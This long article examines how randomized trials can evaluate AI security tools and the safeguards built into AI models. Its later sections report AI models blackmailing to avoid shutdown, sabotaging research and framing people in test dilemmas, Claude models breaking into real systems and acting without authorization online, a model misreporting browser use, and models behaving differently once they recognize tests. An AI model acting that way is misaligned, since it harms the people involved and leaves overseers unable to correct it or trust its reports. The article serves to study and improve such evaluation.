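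The emails came from 93 that Microsoft employees had reported, 11 of them malicious. The agent had judged all 93 correctly, so Bono created errors to see how analysts would respond, switching some verdicts and attaching reasons taken from a similar email. In every queue of 25, the agent appeared to clear one of the five malicious emails and flag one harmless email. Its apparent precision (the share of flagged emails that are malicious) and recall (the share of malicious emails that it flags) were therefore both 80%, close to what Microsoft measures on large samples.

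#### Where the 6.5 comes from

In normal use, the agent closes the emails it considers harmless, and analysts never see them. In the trial, even the analysts who saw the agent's verdicts went through all 25 emails, and Bono then calculated what would have happened if they had received only the flagged ones.

| Malicious share of reported emails | Agent's precision and recall | Calculated gain in malicious emails found per minute |
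|---|---|---|
| 12% | 100% | 6.5 times |
| 12% | 80% | 5.0 times |
| 20% | 100% | 4.0 times |
| 20% | 80% | 3.1 times |

The 6.5 figure is based on the assumption that the agent makes no mistakes. Since 11 of the 93 emails were malicious, an analyst who receives only those 11 sees 8.5 times as many malicious emails per email opened as one who takes all 93 in random order, so a large gain is almost automatic. The agent's 11 correct verdicts out of 11 are weak evidence that it makes no mistakes, because they are compatible with a true recall as low as 72%.

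The last row uses the accuracy that Microsoft itself measures, although Bono calls the row pessimistic. For a queue like Microsoft's, 5.0 is the most reasonable of the four estimates. Even 3.1 would be a large gain if it appeared in practice.

The workflow the analysts actually followed shows a much smaller effect. Those who saw the agent's verdicts took about 50 minutes to work through the whole queue, and the control group took about 57, a difference that could easily be chance (p = 0.47). (The paper labels these times as seconds, but they only make sense as minutes.) The agent did reduce false alarms. Analysts who saw its verdicts correctly cleared 86% of the harmless emails that it had cleared, compared with 65% in the control group.

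#### The emails that the agent missed

When the agent had wrongly cleared a malicious email, 46% of the analysts who saw its verdict missed it too, compared with 17% of the control group. Each analyst saw only one such email, so these percentages represent about 26 of 56 analysts and 9 of 52, but a gap this large would be unlikely by chance (p = 0.001).

Suppose the agent wrongly clears 20 of 100 malicious emails. If it closes those automatically, all 20 get through. Analysts who see the verdicts would miss about nine, and analysts without AI about three. A second look is therefore useful even when analysts see the verdicts, since it catches about eleven of the 20. Bono instead argues that it adds little because analysts tend to agree with the agent, and takes this as a reason to close the emails automatically. The control group's result also suggests an easy safeguard, giving analysts a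 sample of the closed emails without showing them the verdicts.

The errors were artificial, so these numbers may not hold for real errors. Emails that fool the agent in practice may be unusually convincing, in which case analysts without AI would probably miss more than 17% of them.

#### No significant difference is not the same as no difference

Bono also asked whether recall would stay within 3 percentage points of the manual workflow's. For an agent with 80% recall that closes emails by itself, the calculated recall was 70%, compared with 79% for the control group. Adjusting for the analysts' experience reduced the gap to 4 points, which was not significant (p = 0.497). Bono concludes that the productivity gains "imply no protection costs".

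The trial can't support that conclusion. A 4-point fall with that p-value has a 95% confidence interval from roughly 16 points worse to 8 points better. So the agent might have no effect on recall, or the new workflow might let through many more malicious emails.

A non-inferiority trial tests whether a new method is no worse than the old one. Researchers decide in advance the largest loss they would accept, called the margin, and the new method passes only if the confidence interval excludes any loss that large. With a margin of 3 points, the agent would have failed. If it really has no effect on recall, a trial would need roughly thirty times as many analysts for it to pass.

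### The Copilot and Dropzone trials

Three other reports describe laboratory trials of AI assistants. *Randomized Controlled Trials for Security Copilot for IT Administrators* (Bono and Xu, 2024) tested Copilot on people who manage accounts and devices. The Cloud Security Alliance's *Beyond the Hype* (2025) tested a product from Dropzone AI on people with SOC or incident response experience. Dropzone is a member of the alliance, a non-profit, and supported the project.

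| Trial | Participants | Tasks | Time saved | Gain in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edelman and colleagues | 147 professionals | Two simulated attacks | 23% at equal accuracy | 7% |
| Edelman and colleagues | 149 novices | Two simulated attacks | 26% at equal accuracy | 35% |
| Bono and Xu | 181 IT administrators | Three scenarios in a simulated small organization | 30% at equal accuracy | 35% |
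| Cloud Security Alliance | 148 analysts | Two simulated alerts | 45% and 61% | 22% and 29% |

All the overall results favor the AI tool, and randomization makes healthy-adopter bias an unlikely explanation. Novices gained far more accuracy than professionals did. On one task, choosing how to respond to an attack, the professionals were 26% slower with Copilot, possibly because it often took more than 20 seconds to open.

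The comparison "at equal accuracy" relies on a calculation that randomization doesn't protect. Copilot users were more accurate, so the researchers used the relationship between time and accuracy within the control group to estimate how long that group would have needed to match them. But people who take longer may differ from fast workers in other ways, such as being more careful, so giving a fast worker more time would not necessarily make her as accurate. Adding the raw times to the table would be useful.

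Published figures for how much Dropzone improves analysts' accuracy differ. Cloud Security Alliance (2025) announced that analysts with the tool were 22% more accurate on the first alert and 29% more accurate on the second. Virtualization Review's *Cloud Security Alliance AI Report Goes 'Beyond the Hype'* (2025) gives scores of 97% with the tool against 86% without it on the first alert, and 85% against 81% on the second, which are improvements of only 13% and 5%. The two accounts may use different measures of accuracy, so a buyer should ask which one applies before quoting either.

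These trials also had many participants but very few tasks. Dropzone's trial had enough analysts (148) to measure fairly precisely how its tool affects work on two alerts, a suspicious login and unauthorized access to stored files, but not on the thousands of other alerts that a SOC receives. Both test alerts also required a person to confirm an attack, so the trial provides little evidence about false alarms.

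### Trials in everyday work

Laboratory trials are popular partly because real work is awkward to measure. Edelman mentions privacy and the difficulty of deciding what counts as a better result. But researchers have run large trials in working organizations, including some on questions similar to those about AI security tools.

Ho, Mirian and colleagues, in *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice*, sent ten simulated phishing campaigns to more than 19,500 employees of UC San Diego Health over eight months. They randomly assigned which employees would get training after clicking on a phishing link, and which emails each employee would receive. According to UC San Diego's *Cybersecurity Training Programs Don’t Prevent Employees from Falling for Phishing Scams*, the training reduced the likelihood of clicking by only 2%. The email's content mattered far more. Only 1.82%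 of recipients clicked on a request to update their Outlook password, but 30.8% clicked on a supposed change to the vacation policy.

Three quarters of the users spent a minute or less on the training page, and a third closed it immediately. An analysis of only those who read it carefully might have shown a much larger benefit, but a hospital can't limit training to people who will read it carefully.

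The university also relies on a misleading comparison when it reports that more employees fell for the emails as time went on. It compares the 10% who clicked in the first month with the more than half who had clicked at least once by the eighth. If each employee had a constant 10% chance of clicking every month, 57% would have clicked at least once after eight months without anyone becoming more careless.

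The trial did not involve AI, and it measured clicks on harmless test emails, which are a surrogate for stolen passwords. But it shows that an organization can randomize security measures among thousands of staff while they do their normal jobs.

#### AI in breast cancer screening

The Swedish MASAI trial is a good model for testing an AI that shares work with experts. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the trial's final result, from almost 106,000 women who joined in 2021 and 2022. In the control group, two radiologists read every X-ray. In the other group, an AI assigned each X-ray to one or two radiologists and helped them find suspicious areas.

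The primary outcome was interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a screening that found nothing and before the next one is due. They include the cancers that screening missed, much as breaches include the attacks that a SOC missed. There were 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women screened with AI and 1.76 per 1,000 screened without it, a ratio of 0.88 (confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18).

The researchers had decided that AI would be acceptable if it raised the rate of interval cancers by no more than 20%. The upper end of the confidence interval was 18%, so the AI narrowly passed. The trial does not show that AI reduces interval cancers, because the confidence interval includes both a fall and a rise. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* reports that the AI also cut the radiologists' reading work by 44%, so doing no worse on interval cancers was a useful result.

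The final figures also help assess overdiagnosis. Screening with AI found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 without it, a difference of 1.4. Interval cancers fell by only about 0.2 per 1,000. For every seven extra cancers found with AI, roughly one fewer appeared between screenings, and even that reduction is uncertain. The other six might have appeared at a later screening, or never. The position paper argues that the extra cancers were mostly small and invasive, which suggests a real benefit. Only longer follow-up, ideally counting deaths, can show how large that benefit is.

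An earlier analysis, after 80,033 women, was much less informative. *Augmentation or erosion?* recounts that the researchers could only report then that AI did not seem to reduce the number of cancers found. A vendor would also have to wait for the equivalent of interval cancers, for example by searching all the networks in a trial a year later for intruders that the SOCs had missed.

### Felt speed and measured speed

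The trials show that asking SOC analysts whether the AI saves time is a poor substitute for running a trial, though a manager who can't run one may still ask.

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial that METR ran with 16 programmers. The programmers listed 246 real tasks from projects they knew well, and a simulated coin toss decided whether AI was allowed on each task. They expected AI to cut their time by 24%. Tasks took 19% longer with AI (confidence interval 2% to 39%), yet afterwards the programmers believed it had cut their time by 20%.

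Listing the tasks before randomization matters because AI can inflate many other measures of output, such as lines of code or the number of finished tasks. The researchers also checked 54 screen recordings and found three cases of forbidden AI use. The result applies to experts working on large, familiar projects with tools from early 2025, which were much weaker than today's.

Microsoft's trials found similar errors of judgment, even where the tool did save time.

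| Participants | What they thought AI did | What the trial measured |
|---|---|---|
| Security novices with Copilot | Saved 38 minutes | Saved 5 minutes |
| People doing office tasks with Microsoft 365 Copilot | Saved 36 minutes | Saved 12 minutes |
| IT administrators with Copilot | 42% thought it saved over 30 minutes | Saved 18 minutes at equal accuracy |
| Programmers in METR's first trial | Cut their time by 20% | Added 19% |

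The 5-minute figure in the first row is probably too low, because many novices without Copilot gave up early. But in every row the users thought the tool was more helpful than it was. One reason may be that work with AI takes less effort. Copilot users in Bono and Xu's trial found the tasks much less draining, which is a real benefit but a different one.

People who know about such results may answer more cautiously. In a survey by METR (2026), respondents estimated that AI had multiplied the value of their work by 1.3 in March 2025 and by 2 a year later. METR's staff gave the lowest estimates of any group, and METR suspects they had the earlier trial in mind.

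### Keeping a control group without AI

Trials of AI are becoming harder to run because the control group also has AI, a problem researchers call contamination. Bono and Xu's trial of Copilot allowed the control group to use other AI tools, and a quarter of them did, mostly ChatGPT. If those tools had helped them as much as Copilot would have, the trial would have shown only three quarters of Copilot's benefit over working without AI. But for a buyer whose staff already use ChatGPT, the trial made the right comparison.

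Banning AI for some tasks can also affect who joins a trial and which tasks they submit. METR (2026) found this when it repeated its trial, starting in August 2025, with 57 programmers and more than 800 tasks. Many programmers refused to join because they didn't want to do half their work without AI. Of those who joined, 30% to 50% said they held back some tasks because they wanted to use AI for them. One participant finished none of the tasks that had to be done without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which made it easier to refuse.

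Suppose a programmer has ten equally long tasks, and AI would save 80% of the time on three and 5% on the other seven, for an average saving of 27.5% across all ten. If she withholds those three tasks from the trial, it will find a saving of only 5%. Randomization works perfectly on the tasks she submits, but the result leaves out the ones where AI helps most.

Programmers who had been in the first trial were now 18% faster with AI, and new recruits were 4% faster, but both confidence intervals include zero. METR thinks the true gain is probably larger and considers the data very weak evidence of its size. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) reanalyzed the data and estimated a gain of 6% overall, but 12% on tasks where programmers had expected AI to help a lot. That fits METR's explanation, since these are the tasks people would hold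 back from the trial.

METR is considering shorter, better-paid experiments and fixed tasks that participants can't choose. Both would suit a security operations center (SOC), because analysts who would resent six months without AI might accept a day of simulated attacks, and they don't choose which attacks arrive. Randomizing people instead of tasks would stop analysts from picking tasks, but more of them might refuse to take part.

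### The 2026 guidelines

*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation*, a May 2026 proposal by researchers from several universities and AI policy groups, adapts most of its 33 rules from medicine, psychology and economics. Researchers should analyze participants by the group they were assigned to, track who actually used AI, keep the model version fixed, and randomize whole groups instead of individuals if participants could share the tool. They should record harms, including loss of skill and excessive trust in the AI, with the same methods in both arms of the trial. To test whether a tool helps some users more than others, they should expect to need about four times as many participants.

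With 80% power, the proposed significance threshold of 0.005 would increase the number of organizations needed per group from about 10,800 to 18,300 in the trial where the risk of a breach is 2%. It would also change how we interpret several of the results above.

| Finding | p-value | Below 0.005? |
|---|---|---|
| Analysts who see the AI's verdict miss more of the phishing emails it wrongly cleared | 0.001 | Yes |
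| Professionals are 23% faster with Copilot | Given as 0.00 | Yes |
| Professionals are 7% more accurate with Copilot | 0.04 | No |
| Screening with AI detects a larger share of breast cancers | 0.031 | No |
| AI slowed METR's programmers by 19% | About 0.03, from the confidence interval | No |

The guidelines recommend reading p-values as a continuous scale and calling weaker results, such as the last three, suggestive rather than failures. That seems right for the slowdown METR found, which later data have not repeated. But for harms, the stricter threshold could be dangerous. If a trial finds that an AI tool lets more attacks through with p = 0.03, a hospital should not wait for a second trial before checking what the tool has closed.

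Nobody has yet tested whether following the guidelines produces better research, as the paper acknowledges. One of its simplest suggestions is already useful to a buyer. It asks researchers to state their result in one sentence that names the people and task, what the trial assigned them to, the size of the effect with its confidence interval, the comparator and the period. The phishing trial's 11% time saving fits easily into such a sentence, but the 6.5-fold gain doesn't, because the trial assigned nobody to the workflow that would produce it.

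## Testing safeguards built into AI models

Unlike the programmers in METR's second trial, an AI model cannot refuse to join an experiment or hold back tasks. A developer can copy a model exactly, add a safeguard to only one copy and compare the two. It is harder to measure the outcome that matters, which is how the model behaves with millions of users. Developers mostly measure how it behaves on tests.

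### Randomizing models and users

A training method needs more careful testing than a filter that engineers can switch on and off, because training involves chance. A number called the random seed determines the order of the training examples, and two copies of a model trained on the same examples with different seeds will behave slightly differently.

In an experiment that tests a training method, the unit is the trained model, not the answer. A developer who trains one copy of a model with the method and one without, then asks each 10,000 questions, will measure those two models precisely but will have only one example of each kind of training, as in a clinical trial with one hospital in each group.

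Suppose a model's rate of misbehavior has a standard deviation of 4 percentage points across seeds. With one model per group, the standard error of the difference is 4 × √2, or 5.7 points, no matter how many questions the developer asks, so a gap of less than about 11 points could easily be due to chance. With five models per group, the standard error falls to 2.5 points, and a gap of 6 points would be convincing.

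Developers can also randomize users, as a security vendor could randomize its customers, but they have published far fewer such studies.

### Teaching Claude Why

In 2025, Anthropic put AI models into fictional dilemmas and found that models from several companies sometimes behaved very badly, for instance by blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) compared ways of training this behavior out of Anthropic's own models.

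Most of the experiments involved extra training for Claude Sonnet 4 or a smaller model, Claude Haiku 4.5. The original training text for both models was collected before Anthropic published the dilemmas, so it could not have described them. The main outcome was how often a model misbehaved in three traps, which tempted it to blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. The table gives the results for Sonnet 4. A token is a piece of text, often a short word.

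| Extra training | Tokens | Misbehavior in the traps |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 22% |
| Similar traps, in which the assistant does not misbehave | 30 million | 15% |
| Similar traps, in which the assistant also explains its ethical reasons | About 30 million | About 3% |
| More of the same, with reasons | About 85 million | About 1% |
| Advice to users who face a dilemma themselves | 3 million | About 1% |

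The researchers first tried the obvious method, training on thousands of examples that closely resembled the test, but it did little. Adding reasons to the examples helped much more. To get these reasons, the researchers gave Claude extra instructions, such as to be open about its reasoning, while it wrote the examples. They removed the instructions before training.

The advice examples worked as well as 28 times as much text about traps, although they look quite different from the test. In the examples, the user faces the dilemma and the assistant only talks it through. Claude wrote these examples too, then revised each answer to fit its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should think and act. When the researchers left out this revision, the misbehavior rate was 19%, which is a good comparison because it isolates the effect of a single step.

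Kutasov and colleagues also ran a broader automated audit that they had not used for training. Training on traps did not reduce misbehavior in that audit, and the model trained on advice did best overall. They warn that training on the test is risky because it makes misbehavior harder to detect without removing much of it. The heart drugs in CAST similarly suppressed the warning sign without removing the danger.

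Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic trained on such traps before release, fits this pattern. It almost never blackmailed anyone in the test, but in unfamiliar situations it misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which was not trained on such traps. The two models differ in many other ways, so this comparison is weaker evidence than the experiments.

Another experiment trained models on documents about the constitution and stories about AIs that behave well. The comparison models had the same general training in conversation, but without these documents and stories. The rate of blackmail fell from 65% to 19%. These figures don't belong in the table because the models started from an earlier stage of training. In a smaller model, the benefit lasted through later reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good answers.

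These results have some support, because the copies started out identical and the results were similar when the researchers gave each copy the same number of examples. But the researchers don't report repeating the training with different seeds. If seeds matter as much as in the invented calculation above, the fall from 22% to 15% could be due to chance, but the fall to 3% could not. The 3% is also the best result from eight sets of extra instructions, and picking the best of eight usually makes a result look slightly better than it is.

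Another weakness is that Anthropic designed both the traps and the audit. Mukundan and colleagues point out that several measurements can agree because they share one institution's bias. Kutasov and colleagues acknowledge that other companies might get different results, and call for other laboratories to repeat the work.

Seven months later, a colleague, Lindsey (2026), gave a gloomier account of alignment training, which is meant to make a model act as its developer intends. Lindsey wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* that this training often generalizes poorly, and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behavior only in narrow contexts. The two accounts are compatible, because Kutasov and colleagues tried many methods and highlighted those that generalized, while Lindsey describes what often happens.

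Events in the summer of 2026 also showed that a good score on one test guarantees little. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) discusses three incidents in which Claude models broke into real computer systems during security tests, and a fourth in which Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorized actions on the internet. Anthropic blames poor operational security and the models' willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. It had used the newer training methods in every released model since Opus 4.5, which scored 0% on the blackmail test. The incidents don't prove that the training failed, because nobody knows what the same models would have done without it.

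### Safer, or only more capable?

Developers often compare a new model with last year's instead of comparing two copies of the same model. The new model is usually also more capable, and greater general capability alone can raise a safety score. Capability is therefore a confounder, as smoking was in the coffee example.

In *Safetywashing* (2024), Ren, Basart and colleagues measured how closely safety scores follow capability. They gave each of 26 chat models a single capability score based on its results on standard tests of knowledge and reasoning. Then they ranked the models by capability and by each safety test, and calculated the correlation between the rankings. A correlation of 100% means the models are in the same order, 0% means the rankings are unrelated, and −100% means the order is reversed.

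| Safety test | A safer score means | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Judging everyday moral questions correctly | 82% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81% |
| MT-Bench | Giving answers that people would prefer | 79% |
| Discrim-Eval | Treating groups equally in decisions | 33% |
| BBQ, ambiguous questions | Not guessing from stereotypes | −37% |
| Sycophancy | Not just repeating the user's view | −67% |

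For comparison, the capability tests had an average correlation of 67.5% with one another. A developer could therefore raise its ETHICS score just by training a larger model, and present that as progress on safety. Ren and colleagues call this safetywashing. Sycophancy tends to worsen as models become more capable, so a method that reduced it could look useless if the developer introduced it in a more capable model.

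The choice of formula can matter as much as the choice of test. Two common measures, the Brier score and calibration error, are meant to show whether a model's confidence matches its accuracy. Across models, the Brier score had a 95.5% correlation with accuracy, while calibration error had a correlation of only 20.1%.

An improvement can be real even if it correlates highly with capability. If a more capable model repeats fewer misconceptions, its users are better off. But the developer can't credit the improvement to a safety method, and shouldn't count it twice by advertising it as both a capability gain and a safety gain.

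Ren and colleagues studied models from 2024 and earlier. Later work has confirmed part of the problem and found other problems. In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026), Desai, Truong and colleagues ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and found that safety benchmarks with the same label, such as bias, often rank models quite differently. The accuracy score from BBQ, a bias test, agreed more closely with tests of reasoning than with other tests of bias. That score is often the only bias result that companies report when they release a model.

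Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, examined tests for AI agents, models that carry out tasks with tools such as email. One test, R-Judge, asks a model to sort records of agents' actions into safe and unsafe. A program that always answers "unsafe" would catch every unsafe record, and its score would be

2 × 0.527 / (1 + 0.527) = 0.69

where 0.527 is the share of records that are unsafe. That beats five of the 21 models tested, even though all five could tell safe from unsafe to some degree.

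Another test, AgentHarm, gives a model a better safety score the less of a harmful task it completes, so a model can score well by refusing or by being too weak to finish. Llama-3.1-8B, a small model that recognized only 4% of the harmless records in R-Judge as harmless, had the best score of 18 models.

Wang and colleagues also nearly reported a trade-off that disappeared with more models. Among seven models, those that did better on AgentHarm tended to clear fewer harmless records in R-Judge (a correlation of −0.64). Among 18 models, the correlation was 0.02. The researchers describe all their analyses as exploratory because they planned later stages after seeing earlier results.

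Comparing copies of one model removes this confounding, because both start with the same capability. The developer still has to test capability afterwards, since a model that refuses everything would be harmless but useless. In Anthropic's *Automated researchers can reliably mitigate alignment failures* (2026), Claude looked for training fixes for ten kinds of misbehavior. It improved the target benchmarks for all ten, and tests found no loss of capability. But a score that Claude was trying to raise is weak evidence by itself, because the gain may not extend beyond the test, as Kutasov and colleagues found with the traps.

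### When a model recognizes the test

Safety tests need something like the blinding in a placebo trial, because a model that can distinguish a test from real use may behave differently in the two.

In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) at OpenAI asked GPT-5.2 to sort records of its own conversations and tasks into tests and real use. The model labeled as tests at least 98.9% of the records from every group of standard tests, but only 5.38% of the real conversations. The tests were often recognizable from their format, for example when a question looked like an exam.

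A model that can spot a test when asked may not notice one unprompted, or act on it. Some evidence suggests that recognizing a test does affect behavior. *Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment* (2026) cites work by OpenAI and Apollo Research in which models misbehaved more once researchers had removed their awareness of being tested. A test may also make a model look worse than it is, if the model misbehaves because researchers seem to expect it. In *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability*, Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues (2026) studied 37 models that anyone can download and found that the rate of outright refusals was 5.8 percentage points lower when the request was framed as hypothetical.

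A model's ability to recognize tests is especially troublesome if the safeguard itself increases it. Suppose a model misbehaves in 20% of the situations it takes for real and in none that it recognizes as tests. At first it recognizes half the tests, so its measured rate of misbehavior is 10%. After training on similar tests, it recognizes 90% of them and the measured rate falls to 2%, but it still misbehaves 20% of the time in real use. Comparing the trained model with an otherwise identical untrained copy would not show that real-world behavior is unchanged, because the training did cause the lower test score.

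Researchers can look for mentions of testing in a model's written reasoning to tell whether it recognized a test, but this misses some cases. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) used a method that translates a model's internal activity into words and found signs that Claude Opus 4.6 had recognized tests without mentioning it.

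Making tests more realistic helps, but only to a limited extent. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, checks whether a model can tell the institute's tests from records of its own staff using Claude for programming. Its *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) notes that some tasks may be recognisable as tests whatever the setting. For example, a model asked to make a high-stakes decision that nobody yet lets AI models make could reasonably suspect that it is being tested.

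### From forecasts to random release

A random staged release would avoid most of these problems. The developer first applies the new safeguard to a random tenth of users and counts incidents in that group and among the other users. If the safeguard works, the developer extends it to everyone. The users are real, so there is no test for the model to detect, and both groups experience the same news events, fashions and software updates.

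Such a study would need relatively few conversations if the misbehavior were common. GPT-5.4 used its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched for something in about 35 of every 100,000 conversations. By the formula used earlier for breaches, detecting that a safeguard halves this rate would take about 134,000 conversations per group. Detecting that it halves the rate of a disaster that happens once in 10 million conversations would take about 470 million per group.

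When a trial gives a safeguard to only some accounts, someone who wants to misuse the model can open new accounts until one lacks the safeguard. The trial also usually relies on an AI grader to find incidents, so a safeguard that only made misbehavior harder to detect would appear to work. Finally, a developer may not want to withhold protection from anyone, but developers rarely update every user at once, so they could randomize the order in which users receive the safeguard.

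No developer appears to have published a randomized release of this kind with incident rates as the outcome. The nearest example is the OpenAI study, in which Williams and colleagues pre-registered their forecasts. They took real conversations with an earlier model, cut each one off after a user's message, and had GPT-5.4 write the next reply. An AI grader counted 20 kinds of misbehavior in these replies, and later in GPT-5.4's real conversations.

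The researchers had predicted that their forecasts would beat simply assuming no change from the previous model, but the data did not support this (p = 0.66). The forecasts did narrowly beat estimates from OpenAI's usual tests with difficult prompts (p = 0.047). When a rate changed by at least half, the forecasts got the direction right 84% of the time. Their largest error was for the calculator trick, which was 21 times as common as forecast.

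OpenAI also changed the forecasting method after releasing GPT-5.4, though before the researchers looked at the real rates. This makes the forecasts less convincing than ones made before release. Still, pre-registration is meant to get failed hypotheses published, and few studies of safeguards have published one.

The study also shows why simple before-and-after figures are inadequate. Rates of misbehavior often varied more over the life of one model than between one model and the next, partly because OpenAI kept adjusting its instructions to the model.

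Whoever runs a test should also show that it can detect a known fault, because finding nothing is not reassuring if the test misses faults that exist. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues did this by having AI auditors investigate a model that researchers had trained to misbehave. This is a positive control, the counterpart of the negative controls used to look for bias.

### Who should do the testing

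Developers have good reasons for testing their own safeguards. Kutasov and colleagues tried many versions of their training data, which would have been impractical if each version had needed an outside review. Developers also have the best data. When Williams and colleagues replaced OpenAI's recent conversations with WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024, the average forecast was wrong by a factor of 2.44 instead of 1.75. Developers also need to keep some test material secret, because publishing the prompts that defeat a filter would give them to the people the filter is meant to stop.

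Testing by outside organizations can be dangerous. Three of the 2026 break-ins began with a faulty setting in another organization's test environment, where the Claude models were deliberately run without their usual safeguards against hacking.

People who want rigorous third-party assessment, which *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) argues for, can accept much of this. Outsiders need to check only the claims a developer makes in public, not every experiment. They can see private data under a confidentiality agreement, as a company's financial auditors do. A developer can keep successful attacks secret while publishing how many people tried to break the safeguards, for how long and how often they succeeded. Without such checks, the public has to rely on developers to report bad results even though they benefit from reporting good ones.

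Some independent work is already possible. Wang and colleagues, working without institutional backing, tested up to 22 models through paid connections available to any customer. Desai and colleagues released all the model answers for others to reanalyze. Even predictions based on WildChat correctly identified which of two OpenAI models would misbehave less in 64% of comparisons, against 50% expected from guessing. After the 2026 incidents, Anthropic said it was planning an independent review by METR.

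For an important safeguard, the developer and an outside body could divide the work. The developer would choose the method and train five models with it and five without. The outside body would write its own test, keep it secret until training was over, and run it once on all ten models without knowing which had the safeguard. If the safeguard passed, the developer could begin a randomized release, and the outside body would check the incident counts.

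## Where security and AI differ from medicine

Randomized trials suit pills partly because a pill stays the same for years and most diseases change slowly. Attackers change their methods within months, and companies change their AI tools just as quickly. Still, medicine has faced most of these problems, and some of its solutions carry over to security and AI.

### Attackers adapt

*Towards a Science of Trust*, an essay on the theory of security, concludes that "every security claim has a lifetime". Malware scanners, for example, often recognize a malicious program by its signature, a pattern in its code. *Using Camouflaged Cyber Simulations as a Model to Ensure Validity* (Gardner, Waliga and colleagues, 2019) explains that an attacker who alters the code may get past the scanner until its maker updates it. Begoli and colleagues describe attackers who tamper with the data that an AI detector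 learns from, so that it misses their malware. An attacker can also buy the product and practice against it.

Suppose a new tool prevents 40% of breaches when it goes on sale, and this figure halves every six months as attackers learn to evade the tool. A trial in the first year would correctly find an average reduction of about 22%, but in the third year the tool would prevent only about 1% of breaches. Researchers can look for such a decline by reporting the effect for each quarter, but each quarter has only a fourth of the incidents, so its confidence interval is about twice as wide as the full year's.

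Bacteria adapt to antibiotics, as attackers adapt to defenses. In the early 1940s, penicillin could kill nearly all staphylococci, but by the end of the decade more than half of those in some hospitals were resistant. Doctors still value trials of antibiotics, but they also monitor resistance and switch drugs.

Flu vaccines are an even closer comparison, because manufacturers change them to keep up with the virus. US estimates of their effectiveness ranged from 60% in the winter of 2010–11 to 19% in 2014–15. Researchers make these estimates without running a new placebo trial every winter. They test people who see a doctor with flu-like symptoms, and compare the vaccination rates of those who have flu and those who don't. Everyone in the comparison went to a doctor, which removes some of the healthy-user bias.

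A company that helps firms after security incidents could do something similar. Suppose 30 of 100 clients with a malware infection had an AI malware detector, compared with 50 of 100 clients that had a laptop stolen. The detector can't prevent laptop theft, so the second group shows how common the detector is among firms that call for help. The odds of having the detector are 30/70 in the first group and 50/50 in the second, a ratio of 0.43, which suggests that it prevents about 57% of infections. Healthy-adopter bias could still inflate this figure, because firms with the detector may also install patches faster. But the company could repeat the calculation every quarter and see whether the figure was falling.

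Bacteria become resistant through chance mutations, whereas attackers choose what to work on. Criminals may not bother to find a way around a tool that only 200 hospitals use, but they probably will if 20,000 use it. A small trial can therefore exaggerate the benefit of giving the tool to everyone.

Other protections last longer. Woods and Seymour note in *Evidence-based cybersecurity policy?* that patching and closing unneeded entry points have been around for decades. A measure that removes a way in will probably outlast one that recognizes attacks by what they look like. But Woods and Seymour also warn that none of the measures they reviewed would stop a criminal who imitates an executive with a faked video, since the criminal doesn't need to break into anything.

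### Attacks that move to the neighbors

An attacker who fails to get into a firm that uses a security tool may attack a firm in the control group instead. The control group then no longer shows what would have happened without the tool. A trial of a heart pill does not have this problem, because one patient's pill does not affect other patients.

Suppose attackers break into 40 of 200 similar firms each year. Researchers randomly choose 100 firms and give them a tool that halves their break-ins. The table shows three ways attackers might respond.

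| Attackers' response | Break-ins with the tool | Break-ins without it | Trial's estimate | Actual fall in the total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| They attack the other firms as before | 10 | 20 | 50% fewer | 25% (40 to 30) |
| They move on to unprotected firms | 10 | 28 | 64% fewer | 5% (40 to 38) |
| They attack all the firms less | 10 | 14 | 29% fewer | 40% (40 to 24) |

The trial makes the tool look most effective when attackers switch to targets in the control group, which is also when the tool does the least good overall. This switching, called displacement, adds eight break-ins to the control group, nearly half of the gap of 18 between the two groups. If attackers give up instead, the control group benefits too, which hides part of the tool's effect. This could happen if attackers can't tell who has the protection, as with hidden tracking devices in cars.

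Vaccines also protect people who don't get them, and medical researchers can measure this by randomizing whole villages. A security trial could randomize regions or industries, giving the tool to no firms in some, half the firms in others and every firm in the rest. If the tool pushed attacks onto unprotected firms, those in the half-covered groups would have more break-ins than firms in groups without the tool, for example 28 per 100 firms instead of 20. The fully covered groups would show what attackers do when there are no easy targets nearby.

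But attackers on the internet can choose targets anywhere, so they may move to firms outside the trial. If the eight displaced break-ins were spread evenly over 100,000 other firms, the 100 firms in the control group would get almost none of them. The trial would correctly find that the tool halves a buyer's own risk, but it would miss the harm to firms elsewhere. That result may be enough for the buyer, but a government deciding whether to subsidize the tool needs to know how it affects the total number of break-ins.

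### Products that change during the trial

Woods and Seymour contrast security measures with vaccines, which factories make to a fixed standard and doctors give in measured doses. AI products are far less standardized than vaccines. METR (2026) describes a trial in which the research group Active Site tested whether AI helps novices do laboratory work in biology. Companies released four new leading models during the trial's eight weeks.

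*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) reports a trial that randomly assigned 153 novices to use either AI and the internet or the internet alone. AI seemed to help with some individual steps but had no significant effect on completing all three core tasks. The paper lists rapid changes in technology among the reasons for caution in applying the result.

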